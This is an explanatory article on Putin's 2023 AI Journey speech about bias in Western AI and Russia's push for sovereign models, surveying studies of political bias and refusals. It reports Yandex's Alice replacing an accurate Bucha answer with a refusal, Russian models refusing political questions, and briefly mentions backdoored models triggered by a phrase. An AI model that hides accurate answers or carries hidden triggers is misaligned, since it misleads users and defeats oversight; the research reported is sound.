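# Putin's 2023 AI Journey speech on bias in Western AI and the case for Russian models

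## What Putin said at the AI Journey conference in November 2023

On 24 November 2023, Russian President Vladimir Putin spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow. He said Western AI systems were often biased and sometimes "cancelled" Russian culture. He argued that Russia could not safely let such systems dominate at home and had to build its own, and he promised a revised national strategy for doing so. He has repeated the argument at later conferences.

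State-controlled Sber, Russia's largest bank, organises AI Journey. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, moderated the session at which Putin spoke. Gref has spent years turning the former Soviet savings bank into something closer to a technology company. According to *Putin says West cannot have AI monopoly*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, Gref told Putin in June 2023 that Sber was making about $3 billion a year from $1 billion of AI investments. In April 2023 Sber had also announced GigaChat, a chatbot meant to rival America's ChatGPT, though only in test mode (*Putin Says Russia Must Rival Dangerous Western AI*, The Moscow Times, 2023). A call for Russian models was therefore good for Sber's business, which helps to explain the venue but doesn't make the call wrong.

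The 2023 conference was the eighth and ran for three days. *AI Journey International conference Moscow* (2023), a sponsored article in Business Report, reported over 200 speakers from countries including Russia, India, China, Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia, the UAE and South Africa, and named no Western country. At the 2019 conference, Putin asked companies for a set of moral rules on how people and AI should interact, as TASS, the state news agency, reported in *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. In 2022 he spoke there about the mass introduction of AI across the economy within the decade, according to TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade*.

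A few days after that 2022 speech, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies and investors around the world rushed to follow. Russia was badly placed to join them. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, thousands of IT workers left the country to avoid mobilisation, and Western sanctions blocked access to computer parts, The Moscow Times reported. Sanctions had also cut Russian researchers off from Western colleagues. The Reuters report in Aaj News placed Russia in a second tier of AI countries, with India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and several European states, far behind the United States and China.

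### Language models and their training data

The speech was mostly about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. ChatGPT and GigaChat are built on large language models, programs that generate language by predicting how a text will continue. During training, the model goes through a very large amount of text, called the training data, and at each point predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Developers usually train the model further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others, to make it helpful and keep it within certain limits.

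Bias can enter at either stage. The training data may contain a great deal about one country and little about another, and the developer's preferences may reflect the manners and politics of the place where the developer works. *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2024), an opinion article that The Moscow Times first ran ten days before the speech, said that ChatGPT's training included ten times as much English as Russian, so its answers would be far more likely to resemble those in English-language media. Russian is the second or third most common language online but accounts for only about 5% of the total. A developer who collects whatever is on the internet will therefore reproduce the imbalance without intending to.

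### The argument in four claims

Putin spoke for more than half an hour, according to Meduza, an independent Russian outlet that retold the speech in *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023). Much of that time went on practical uses: cheaper oil and gas wells, safer shipping along the Northern Sea Route, AI as an assistant to doctors and teachers. The argument about the West comes down to four claims, here in logical order (in Meduza's retelling the remarks on bans come first):

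1. Models trained on Western data carry Western norms, and they neglect or erase Russian culture.
2. The dominance of such models in Russia is dangerous.
3. Banning AI is no way out, because a country that bans it only falls behind.
4. Russia must therefore build its own models, on its own values and its own data.

*Problem of the "Digital Cancellation" of the Russian Citizens* (Diskin, 2024) quotes, in Russian, a passage of the Kremlin transcript that is the fullest record of the cultural claim. Putin said that some Western search engines, like generative models, often work selectively and with bias, and at times "simply ignore and cancel" Russian culture. In his example, a machine is given a creative task and solves it using only English-language data, which suits its developers. The algorithm may then indicate to the machine that Russian culture, science, music and literature do not exist.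 He called this a kind of "cancellation" in the digital space. The Russian wording has more hedges ("some", "often", "at times", "may, for example") than some of the English versions. The Associated Press (AP) translation, which Euronews ran in *Vladimir Putin plans AI boost in Russia* (2023), drops the first "some", so the charge applies to Western systems in general.

Putin named no model in this passage and cited no answer that a model had given. His illustration, taken literally, is also hard to reconcile with his own description of the technology. TASS quoted him describing programs trained on knowledge from "across the entire global Internet network", which includes more than English text. Diskin, a legal scholar at Moscow's Higher School of Economics who sympathizes with Putin's complaint, notes that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini all handle Russian rather well, which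 a program trained only on English could not do. The claim is much more plausible if it is about proportions. When a model's training data contains ten times as much English text as Russian, its answers may omit Russian books, events and opinions even though the model has data on them.

Putin also objected to the values of many modern systems, which, in the AP translation, he said reflect "Western ethics, norms of behaviour, public policy to which we object". His remark about music and literature, by contrast, concerns gaps in knowledge. A model could be trained on all of Chekhov's work and still give advice on family life that the Russian government dislikes. More Russian text might fill the gaps, but it would not necessarily change the advice, which depends on both the data and what the developer rewards. Putin added that AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic", and in Meduza's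 retelling, he warned that the same thing could happen to other cultures.

Putin called a monopoly of such foreign technology in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and impermissible", according to the TASS translation in *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous'*. Reuters quoted him as calling the systems "alien". His reason was cultural. He said heritage is the key factor in preserving national identity in a time of technological revolution. The step connecting these two statements is missing but easy to supply. If people come to rely on machines for information, schooling and entertainment, the picture of Russia that the machines present will gradually become the picture that Russians have. Putin gave no evidence for this forecast in the passages the agencies quoted. It also assumes that Russians are using the foreign systems, which officially they could not do. Diskin writes that from 2023 the foreign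 services, including ChatGPT, barred users in Russia.

Putin rejected proposals, then being debated elsewhere, to pause work on generative AI and "so-called strong" AI, according to *AI opens 'new chapter' of human existence* (2023), a report by the state broadcaster RT. He said a ban was "simply impossible" because the technology would develop somewhere else and Russia would fall behind, and that everyone with the means to develop AI shared this view. The argument is fairly strong when applied to one country acting alone, but much weaker against a pause that all the leading countries observe together, because the technology would then have nowhere else to develop. Later in the speech, Putin predicted agreement between states.

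The remaining option was for Russia to build its own models. Putin counted Russia among the few countries with their own generative AI and language models. He named GigaChat and the image generator Kandinsky, both from Sber, and YandexGPT and the image generator Shedevrum, both from Yandex, the country's main search company, according to TASS's *Putin highlights need to strengthen Russia’s competitive advantage in AI industry*. He said he would soon approve a new edition of the national AI strategy, with more research on language models and more supercomputer capacity, as Interfax reported in *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*.

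Putin said the foundation of Russian models should be "our traditional values" together with the Russian language and the languages of Russia's other peoples. "Traditional values" is the Russian state's term for the moral and cultural norms it sets against Western ones. AP reported that Putin had promoted them during a long crackdown on the opposition and civil society, which had grown harsher since the invasion. In Meduza's account, the ethical guides are Tolstoy, Dostoevsky and Chekhov, along with the science-fiction writers Belyayev and Yefremov.

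Someone could accept Putin's claims about culture, dominance and bans and still not accept his conclusion as it stands, because it also requires that Russia be able to build models good enough for people to choose them. Putin asked for a model with a Russian foundation and did not promise a neutral one, so his objection to Western systems can only be that their values are not Russia's, not that they rest on somebody's values.

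### World culture, archives and BRICS

Putin also said, in remarks that short news reports mostly left out, that Russian models should reflect "all the riches and diversity of world culture" and the wisdom of every civilisation, and that this would make them more competitive. This seems slightly at odds with his demand for a foundation in traditional values. The two are compatible if a model draws its knowledge from all cultures but bases its judgments on traditional values, though Putin did not make that distinction in the published quotations.

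Putin also said that authorities at all levels, libraries and archives should help create datasets for machine learning and supply them "promptly and free of charge", as quoted by TASS. This proposal is the speech's clearest response to his complaint because it targets the shortage of Russian text. Much of what libraries and archives hold has never been online, so it would add to the small amount of Russian text already on the internet. Putin wanted humanities scholars to join the work and cited as a precedent a national collection of Russian-language texts that institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences had prepared with Yandex.

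The rest of the neglected material was about other countries. Russia was to chair BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, in 2024. Putin proposed that its members discuss AI rules and the use of Russian expertise that year, according to *Putin Proposes Dialogue on Using Russia's AI Know-How Within BRICS* (2023), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the technological world of the future "must be multipolar", with friendly countries having access to Russian AI. His remedy for dependence on Western systems was therefore partly an offer to export Russian ones, and a country that accepted it would still depend on a foreign supplier. In January 2024 Putin instructed the government and the foreign ministry to put AI ethics on the BRICS agenda, as TV BRICS reported in *Ethics in the field of AI is on the agenda* (2024).

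Putin compared AI with nuclear technology, which international agreements already govern, and hoped for similar worldwide rules on AI. He said that once governments feel the threat of AI's uncontrolled spread, "a desire to reach agreement will come immediately" (AP translation). His view of bans implies that, until then, each country has good reason to keep developing AI.

### Where "cancel" came from

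Putin had already used the word "cancel" on 25 March 2022, a month into the full-scale invasion, at a televised meeting with winners of state arts prizes. He complained of Western "cancel culture", the practice of publicly shunning people whose opinions give offence, and said there were now "attempts to cancel an entire 1,000-year-old country, our people", according to Interfax's *West's ruling elites encourage discrimination of all things Russian*. He said Tchaikovsky, Shostakovich and Rachmaninoff were disappearing from concert posters, and likened the treatment of Russian books to the Nazi campaign against unwanted literature in the 1930s.

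Putin's complaint had some basis, but he greatly exaggerated it. *Putin says West trying to cancel Russian culture, including Tchaikovsky* (2022), a Reuters report published by the Cyprus Mail, describes cancelled events that mostly involved living artists who had voiced support for the war. The best known was the conductor Valery Gergiev, whom the Munich Philharmonic dismissed after he failed to condemn the invasion. Far fewer cancellations involved dead artists. The Cardiff Philharmonic dropped Tchaikovsky's *1812 Overture*, and media reported similar decisions in Japan and Croatia. Madrid's Teatro Real also called off performances by the Bolshoi Ballet, and three big auction houses cancelled sales of Russian art in London.

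Putin was already using the word "cancel" loosely. Firstpost, which called cancel culture a "personal obsession" of his, noted that in the same remarks he said the West had cancelled the author J.K. Rowling over her views on gender, and that Japan had cancelled the fact that the United States dropped the atomic bombs.

In 2022, every cancellation was a decision by someone, such as an orchestra, an opera house or an auctioneer. A language model can leave Russian composers out of an answer because its training data contained few pages about them, without anyone having decided to omit them. By using the word "cancel" for AI as well, Putin suggested hostile intent, as did his aside about data that suits the developers. Evidence that the data is imbalanced does not show such intent.

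Diskin later credited Putin with being the first to apply the idea of cancel culture to what was happening to Russians online, and borrowed the term "digital cancellation" for a legal argument. But Diskin's main examples are companies that withdrew chatbots, games and payment services from users in Russia, whereas Putin was complaining about what Western systems contain.

### First reports abroad

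Foreign coverage on the day was mostly about rivalry. The AP story, which Quartz ran as *Putin to boost AI work in Russia to fight a Western monopoly* (2023), opened with the strategy and the monopoly and turned to culture several paragraphs later. AFP's *Putin says Russia must rival 'dangerous' Western AI* (2023) mentioned both the monopoly and the "biased" chatbots in its first sentence. Reuters contrasted Putin's ambitions with the war, emigration and sanctions. By contrast, *By Implementing AI Into all Spheres of Life* (2023), a long article in the Indian trade magazine Electronics Era, reads like the organiser's press release, covering doctors, teachers and supercomputers but omitting the attack on Western models.

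Commentary followed within days. In *Putin Reveals Russia's AI Ambitions to Counter Western Dominance*, McKay wrote that the cultural claim echoed a growing body of research on bias in systems developed mainly in English. McKay also named ChatGPT as the target of a charge that Putin had made without naming anyone. Dubow (2023) challenged Putin's conclusion in *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators*, writing that the state of Russian AI was "grim" and that Putin's own policies were largely to blame.

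## Are Western language models biased against Russia?

Western language models are somewhat biased, though not quite in the way Putin described. Developers train them mostly on English text, and in experiments they lean towards Western liberal values. On the war in Ukraine they usually contradict Moscow, but mainly where the evidence also contradicts it, and some of their errors favour Moscow. The main Russian systems have biases of their own and refuse political questions more often than most Western ones.

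"Bias" can mean at least four things here, and a model may have one without the others. It may have limited knowledge of Russian culture, which would probably explain a list of the ten greatest novelists that omits Tolstoy and Dostoevsky. It may default to Western norms, for example by treating the usual American answer to whether adult children should obey their parents as the only reasonable one. It may take a political stance, such as favouring one government's account of who began the war in Ukraine, or it may refuse to answer that question.

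Russia launched the full-scale invasion in February 2022, so a model that names Russia as the attacker is right, and Moscow's objection doesn't make that answer biased. A model would be biased if it judged the same act differently depending on which country committed it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a way to test for this double standard. Models rate how badly a fictional bombing of an apartment building breaks international law, then rate it again with the roles of Russia and Ukraine swapped. Since nothing else changes, any difference in the ratings can only come from the countries' names.

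### How much of the training data is Russian

Putin spoke of a machine that uses "only English-language data". The early models whose makers published figures were trained mostly on English, but not exclusively. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. English made up 89.7% of the training data for Llama 2, which Meta released four months before the speech. Russian made up 0.13%, although it accounts for about 5% of the web. German, at 0.17%, and French, at 0.16%, were about as underrepresented, even though Germany and France are NATO members.

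A small share of a huge collection is still a lot of text. Llama 2's training data came to about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 0.13% in Russian is more than a thousand times the length of *War and Peace*. Models can also learn about Russia from English pages, including those written by the Russian state. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, for articles from state media. Russian outlets supplied 8.26 million of the English pages, more than the outlets of any country except the United States. They also supplied 6.22 million pages in other languages, more than any other country's outlets.

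State media make up well under 1% of the English pages, so these numbers don't mean that Moscow's view dominates, though it can be prominent on narrow topics. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media in English and found that Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements on most Crimea-related subjects. They also had four models consult a country's state media before answering questions about disputed territories. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the models consulted its English articles, which are written for foreigners.

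Filtering is the nearest thing to the deliberate exclusion that Putin alleged. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, describes extra filtering of Russian-language web pages by topic to keep out state propaganda. The model's developers argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the Russian web over-represents the official view. That seems a fair reason, and such a filter would not remove literature like Chekhov's, but it is still a decision to give the model less of what Russian websites contain.

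### Western norms

Training data explains only part of a model's values. In later training, developers reward some kinds of answer, following grading rules that contain norms about what is fair, offensive or balanced. Most of the people who write those rules for Western models live in Western countries. Developers may also add a separate filter that blocks some questions and answers.

The broadest test of models' values, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), measured them indirectly. It asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable the description was. The researchers had tagged each person with political positions, so they could see what kinds of people each group of models described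 favourably.

Western models were relatively favourable to people with tags such as equality, minority groups and human rights, and relatively critical of those with tags such as nationalisation, Marxism and Russia/USSR. Models from Russian organisations (GigaChat, YandexGPT and the smaller Vikhr) were relatively favourable to people tagged with traditional morality, anti-imperialism and Russia/USSR.

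This is good evidence for Putin's claim that Western systems carry Western norms. It is weaker evidence of unfairness, because the scores are relative and nobody checked whether a given person deserved a kind description. Western models also don't all lean the same way. Buyl and colleagues found that American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was an outlier even among Western systems when it answered in French or Spanish.

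### Answers on history and the war

Researchers at Russian institutes, one of whom also works at Sber's AI division, have tested political stance more directly. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues collected 109 historical events on which two of four countries (the United States, Britain, China and the USSR) disagreed. They gave each model a neutral description and both national accounts, then asked it to choose one account, call both wrong or call both equally right. For the 25 events on which the USSR and the United States disagreed, the models made the following choices in English.

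| Model | Soviet account | US account | Both wrong | Both equally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 16% | 76% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 16% | 24% | 8% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 12% | 52% | 8% | 28% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 28% | 64% | 0% | 8% |

Salnikov and colleagues conclude that the models have an explicit bias towards the United States. Sber's model (last row) chose the American account more than twice as often as the Soviet one, and it also preferred the British and Chinese accounts to the Soviet ones. This result is awkward for Putin because it shows that building a model in Russia evidently doesn't guarantee that it will favour Moscow's version of history.

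The percentages don't show whether a model favored a country or chose its accounts because they were more accurate. Both Soviet and American claims about the Cold War were sometimes false, so an unbiased judge wouldn't necessarily split 50–50. The researchers had also used Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini to draft some of the texts before revising them, and the drafts may have argued one side's case better than the other's. The choices were also easy to change. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, GPT-4o-mini chose the Soviet account over the American one in 48% of cases, compared with 16% without that instruction.

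Recent tests suggest that Western chatbots name Russia as the aggressor in the current war but often include some of its arguments. On 21 July 2026, Russia Matters' *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) put nine questions in English to free chatbots from five countries. America's Claude, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek all said that Russia had started the war. Asked who was responsible for the war continuing, Claude put Russia first but added that some analysts also cite Ukraine's refusal to cede territory, while Mistral divided responsibility among Russia, Ukraine and the Western countries that supply arms. Only the Ukrainian chatbot, Lapathoniia, said that Russia had the advantage. The test used only one answer to each question, so its results are little more than a set of examples.

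*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports a more systematic audit. Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, put seven questions about the war to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed Kremlin propaganda outright, but in 5–19% of cases they presented a documented fact as a matter of perspective. When asked who provoked the conflict, for example, Grok called the matter "highly contentious" (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*).

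The fault Samokhodskyi found in Western models helps Moscow. But all seven questions in the audit concerned Kremlin narratives, so a chatbot that repeated every false rumour from Kyiv could have got full marks. The audit can show that Western models mostly resist Russian falsehoods, but not that they treat the two sides alike.

Other measurements point in different directions:

- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 prompts in five Western European languages to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Some 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. A citation isn't an endorsement, but it does show that Russian material reaches the chatbots.
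- *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined how four models wrote about the fighting when they made forecasts. They used between 6.7 and 14.1 words of success for every word of failure about Russia, against 1.4 to 2.5 for Ukraine. Many of the forecasts concerned whether Russia would capture territory, which probably explains part of the gap.
- In *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon gave 27 downloadable models 2,803 questions, each with four answers from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. Canadian models were the friendliest to Ukraine, yet only 30.8% of their answers were pro-Ukrainian, as Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reported.
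- *The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience* (2026) analysed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude described the war in November 2024. Their emphasis and moral tone were close to those of most American and European news organisations, with Russia as the aggressor and Ukraine as the victim.

The last result best supports Putin's argument. A chatbot can get every fact right and still take its tone and choice of subjects from the Western press. But none of these experiments followed users over time, so they can't test whether such answers will change how Russians see their own country, as Putin fears.

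### How far the language of the question matters

Russians would mostly ask questions in Russian, and the evidence on answers in that language conflicts. In Samokhodskyi's audit, DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers (29%) used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion. That sample is small, but Buyl and colleagues found a similar pattern with far more data. Across all the models, descriptions in Russian were relatively favourable to people with the Russia/USSR tag and more critical of the West.

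Salnikov and colleagues, however, translated their questions into Russian, French and Chinese and saw only marginal changes. This may be because their prompts contained both national accounts, so the model had the same material in every language. With an open question, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and Russian pages about Crimea differ from English ones. ISD also found little effect, according to Riddle, a site of Russian political analysis, but the five languages ISD tested didn't include Russian.

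The language of a question can also affect whether a chatbot answers it. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat could judge political claims, and found that both were more likely to give no answer in Russian or Ukrainian than in English. This put Russian speakers at a disadvantage, but Ukrainian speakers shared it, so hostility to Russia is an unlikely cause.

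If Buyl and colleagues are right, a Russian who writes to a Western chatbot in Russian gets answers somewhat closer to Russian opinion than an American who writes in English. That would make the chatbots less "alien" than Putin supposed, though the answers in Russian may also contain more propaganda.

### The same tests on Russian models

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) counted refusals in 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often about people born in Russia. Some of their refusals repeated the same text for quite different people, which suggests a filter outside the model. In one Russian answer about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT said only that the internet had many sites on the topic and offered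 a link to Yandex's search engine.

Among Western models, Gemini refused most often when Google's default safety filters were on, but its refusals mostly concerned people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions in the answers models did give, such as leaving out a crime that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Claude and YandexGPT were among the models that omitted most. This measure is less reliable than the count of refusals, because those two models also wrote shorter answers and most of the models that set the standard were Western. The researchers call both refusals and omissions "censorship" but say they often can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

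Yandex's assistant Alice gave the most extreme answers in Samokhodskyi's audit. In Russian it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six answers out of seven, and in English it refused six of the seven questions. Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice producing a correct answer about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, then replacing it with a refusal. In his opinion article *I tested Russia's AI*, he calls this proof that the system "knows the truth" and was programmed to hide it. The project's own page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, is more careful and says that the audit doesn't aim to prove intent or infer causes. The recording is still strong evidence of a filter that works on finished answers.

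Russia Matters tested Alice in English six months later and found it more forthcoming. It declined to answer three of the nine questions, all three about who started the war or was responsible for it, but answered "Russia" to one of them when prompted again. It also said that the conflict was a war and not a "special military operation". The test didn't include Russian, so these answers don't show what a Russian user would have seen.

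Tests of refusals and war narratives don't show whether Russian models know Russian culture better. According to *GigaChat Family* (2025), the GigaChat 2 models led by 7% to 33% on a test built from Russia's school-leaving exam. But that exam mostly tests language and comprehension, and a model can do well on it and still confuse Leskov with Leontiev. Developers have begun to treat cultural knowledge as a separate skill. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), about a small model with a Russian focus, evaluates it separately from general ability in Russian, and *RusCode* (2025) is a benchmark of Russian cultural concepts for image generators. Such tests are much more relevant to Putin's complaint about music and literature than tests about the war.

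### Is one tilt as good as another?

Critics can fairly object that if Western models favour people who stand for equality and Russian ones favour people who stand for traditional morality, a user who switches to a Russian model only replaces one bias with another.

Defenders of Russian models can reply that no model can be neutral. Buyl and colleagues take this idea seriously, citing the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs open competition between ideologies rather than a pretence of standing above them. Noels and colleagues even recommend investment in "indigenous AI systems", so that people can choose among models with different outlooks. I think the defenders' reply is right on questions of value. Nobody can show that a Californian view of family duty is the neutral one, and Russians have as good a claim as anyone to a model that starts from their own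 view.

The reply doesn't apply to factual claims. The claim that Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha is false regardless of anyone's values. The reply also doesn't excuse refusals, because a model that won't discuss Russian politicians adds no Russian viewpoint to the competition.

A Russian model does not have to answer as Alice does. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's downloadable model Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had adapted: Saiga for Russian, and Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian. On ten disputed subjects, each model had to divide 100% between a position that the researchers considered factual and the Kremlin's position. On analytical questions in Russian, Saiga gave the factual position 78% on average, Gemma 70% and Lapa 50.5%. On whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Saiga gave the factual position 95% and Lapa 30%.

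The exact numbers are unreliable. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma's figure in Russian rose from 35% to 75% when the researchers made the question more conversational. But Saiga's results suggest that a model can be fluent in Russian and still reject the Kremlin's account of the war. Alice's answers are therefore probably due more to the choices of the people who control it than to the Russian language.

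## What "foreign monopoly" and "sovereign model" mean

Putin was right that depending on foreign models is risky. Foreign companies can withdraw a service, and after 2022 many withdrew theirs from Russia. But "monopoly" was the wrong word, because several companies competed and the best-known chatbot was officially unavailable to Russians when he spoke. "Sovereign model" had no fixed meaning in 2023. A law Putin signed in July 2026 defines it by ownership, servers, control over training and approved values, but not by chips.

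### Was there a monopoly?

A monopoly is a market with a single seller, but in November 2023 Russians could already use GigaChat and YandexGPT, while ChatGPT was officially closed to them. Diskin cites a Hindustan Times article on why ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, Russia, China and North Korea. Italy's ban lasted about four weeks in the spring of 2023, so ChatGPT was closed to Russians at least six months before the speech. Some Russians evidently used Western models anyway, since Putin later heard a complaint about officials who did.

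The choice has widened since then. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compete with one another, with France's Mistral and with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so the charge of monopoly is not literally true.

The argument against a foreign monopoly is better when it is about jurisdiction. American companies that compete for customers still obey the same government, so if Washington forbids them to serve Russia, having ten suppliers is no safer than having one. A Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but make Russia dependent on Beijing. By November 2025, Putin was using a phrase that fits this argument better than "foreign monopoly", saying that Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*.

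### Being cut off

Putin described this danger on 26 November 2026, again at AI Journey. He said Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad can "press a button, and everything stops working", the business daily Kommersant reported in *Putin: AI Must Not Be Used Against Russia* (2026). He recalled that foreign partners had "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position.

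Diskin gives the examples of Microsoft, Google and Sony. In March 2022 Microsoft announced only that it would stop new sales in Russia, but it later barred Russians from Copilot too, including the free version built into Windows 11. By mid-2024 Google officially offered Gemini in 239 countries and territories but not in Russia, where it still provided search, email and YouTube. Sony closed its PlayStation Network even to Russians who had already paid. It also kept the network closed in neighbouring Kazakhstan, where a deputy minister said the company's reason was that Russians could open accounts at Kazakh banks.

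Diskin calls the withdrawals collusion and discrimination by nationality. His evidence for collusion is mainly that the companies acted at about the same time, but the invasion, the sanctions and the risk to their reputations gave each of them a reason to leave without any agreement. He concedes that sanctions on Russian banks make paid services difficult to provide, but says they can't explain the closure of free ones. The motive hardly matters to Putin's argument, because a factory that loses its software has the same problem whether the supplier was conspiring or complying with the law. The cause is more important for other countries, since one that hasn't invaded its neighbour is much less likely to be cut off.

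Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, remove most of this danger. Once a Russian company has a copy of Qwen on its own machines, nobody in China can switch it off. If the developer stopped publishing new versions, the company would gradually fall behind, but it could keep using the copy it had.

In the same remarks, Putin also worried that foreigners might use a program "covertly and in their own interests". Downloading a model does less to address this, because its developer could have trained it to give slanted answers on certain subjects, or to behave differently when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Nobody can yet reliably find such behaviour by inspecting a model's billions of parameters.

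### Leaking data

Text entered into a chatbot normally goes to the supplier's computers. An official who pastes a draft decree into a foreign chatbot gives the draft to a company that must obey its own country's courts and security services.

Igor Ashmanov, a Russian IT entrepreneur who has long campaigned for "digital sovereignty", raised this with Putin in December 2025 at a meeting of the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst based in Kyiv, summarises the exchange in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Ashmanov warned that officials were relying on superior Western models for their daily work and would inevitably leak state secrets. Putin acknowledged the risks but said that the adoption of AI was irreversible and needed strict human control. Sokolov takes "human" to mean "state" and sees a plan to stop foreign algorithms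 from undermining Putin's authority, which is a lot to infer from one word.

Ashmanov's warning is convincing on state secrets. It is also embarrassing for Russian developers, because officials who could use GigaChat presumably choose Western models for their quality. But a Russian model isn't the only remedy. The risk of leaks depends on where a model runs, and a ministry that runs a downloaded foreign model on its own isolated servers sends no data abroad.

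A domestic service doesn't protect everyone equally. Whatever people type into GigaChat goes to Sber, which the state controls. A defence official would want that, but a journalist who writes about corruption in the defence ministry may be at greater risk with their data in Moscow than in California.

### Shaping opinion from abroad

In 2023 Putin complained mainly about what Western models leave out. His later speeches focus more on how models affect their users.

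On 11 December 2024, Putin told AI Journey that Russia needed its own research on new AI for the sake of its "worldview sovereignty". According to the Kremlin transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (President of Russia, 2024), he argued that people still set the principles of AI, guided by their values, language, history and national interests. He said Russian work should therefore draw on the country's philosophers, "secular and religious thinkers", historians and linguists. He later offered to help other countries build models and said that the algorithms must be "clear, open, and unbiased". It is hard to see how they could be unbiased if all developers build in their own nation's interests.

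On 19 November 2025, Putin spoke of "value-based sovereignty". He said that AI models were becoming one of the main tools for spreading information and could influence people's worldviews, TASS reported. He wanted Russian specialists to supervise the country's models at every stage, from training to testing the final product.

A year later he went further. *Putin: AI Model Imperceptibly Shapes the Values of Millions* (RIA Novosti, 2026) quotes him as saying that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly suggests" them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. According to Kommersant's *Putin Calls for Training AI Models on Domestic Values* (2026), he said that digitising data for Russian models was a matter of both technological independence and the sovereignty of "our thinking". He added that Russia should not only preserve its identity but also prove the advantage of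 its values.

The newer argument is closer to the evidence than the claim that a machine might treat Russian literature as non-existent, since models do tend to carry their makers' values. But while libraries can supply missing books, a state can use the newer argument to justify controlling almost any answer a model gives, on the grounds that it is protecting its citizens' thinking.

Putin also said that science had this year confirmed what had been an intuition, according to Telyashev's (2026) *Putin Warns of the Threat of Foreign Values Through Neural Networks*, on the state broadcaster's site Vesti. He named no study in the published remarks, and the experiments on bias didn't measure whether users adopt a model's values.

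If influence is dangerous because people don't notice it, a model trained on values approved by the Russian state is dangerous too. If Putin answers that these are Russians' own values, he has to explain who decides what they are. Russians disagree about religion, family and politics, and a choice of several models would protect their independence better than a single model with an approved outlook.

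Russia's recent treatment of online platforms suggests that a domestic supplier can become dominant with the state's help. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall*, a study by a Polish institute that researches eastern Europe, describes how the authorities slowed YouTube from September 2024 without formally banning it. By February 2025, YouTube's traffic had fallen by 80%, and the Kremlin-controlled network VKontakte had overtaken it in users. In 2025 the authorities also restricted WhatsApp and Telegram while promoting a "national messaging app", Max. OSW adds that some of those lobbying to remove foreign platforms come from technology firms close to the Kremlin. Sber would have similar advantages over a foreign rival, although a language model is a different product.

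### The layers of a sovereign model

A sovereign model is one a country can build, run and control without depending on foreigners. Almost no model fully meets this definition, so it helps to consider each layer separately. Domestically made chips and trained parameters mainly protect against being cut off, domestic servers against leaks, and control over training data and values against foreign influence. Ownership affects all of these because the owner decides what happens to the other layers.

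The table applies the layers to three typical cases, assuming that all the chips are imported.

| Layer | Trained from scratch in Russia | Chinese open-weight model retrained on Russian text | Foreign model on Russian servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Russian | Russian for the new version, Chinese for the original | Foreign |
| Servers | In Russia | In Russia | In Russia |
| Training data | Chosen in Russia | Mostly chosen in China | Chosen abroad |
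| Trained parameters | Produced in Russia | Produced in China, adjusted in Russia | Produced abroad |
| Chips | Imported | Imported | Imported |
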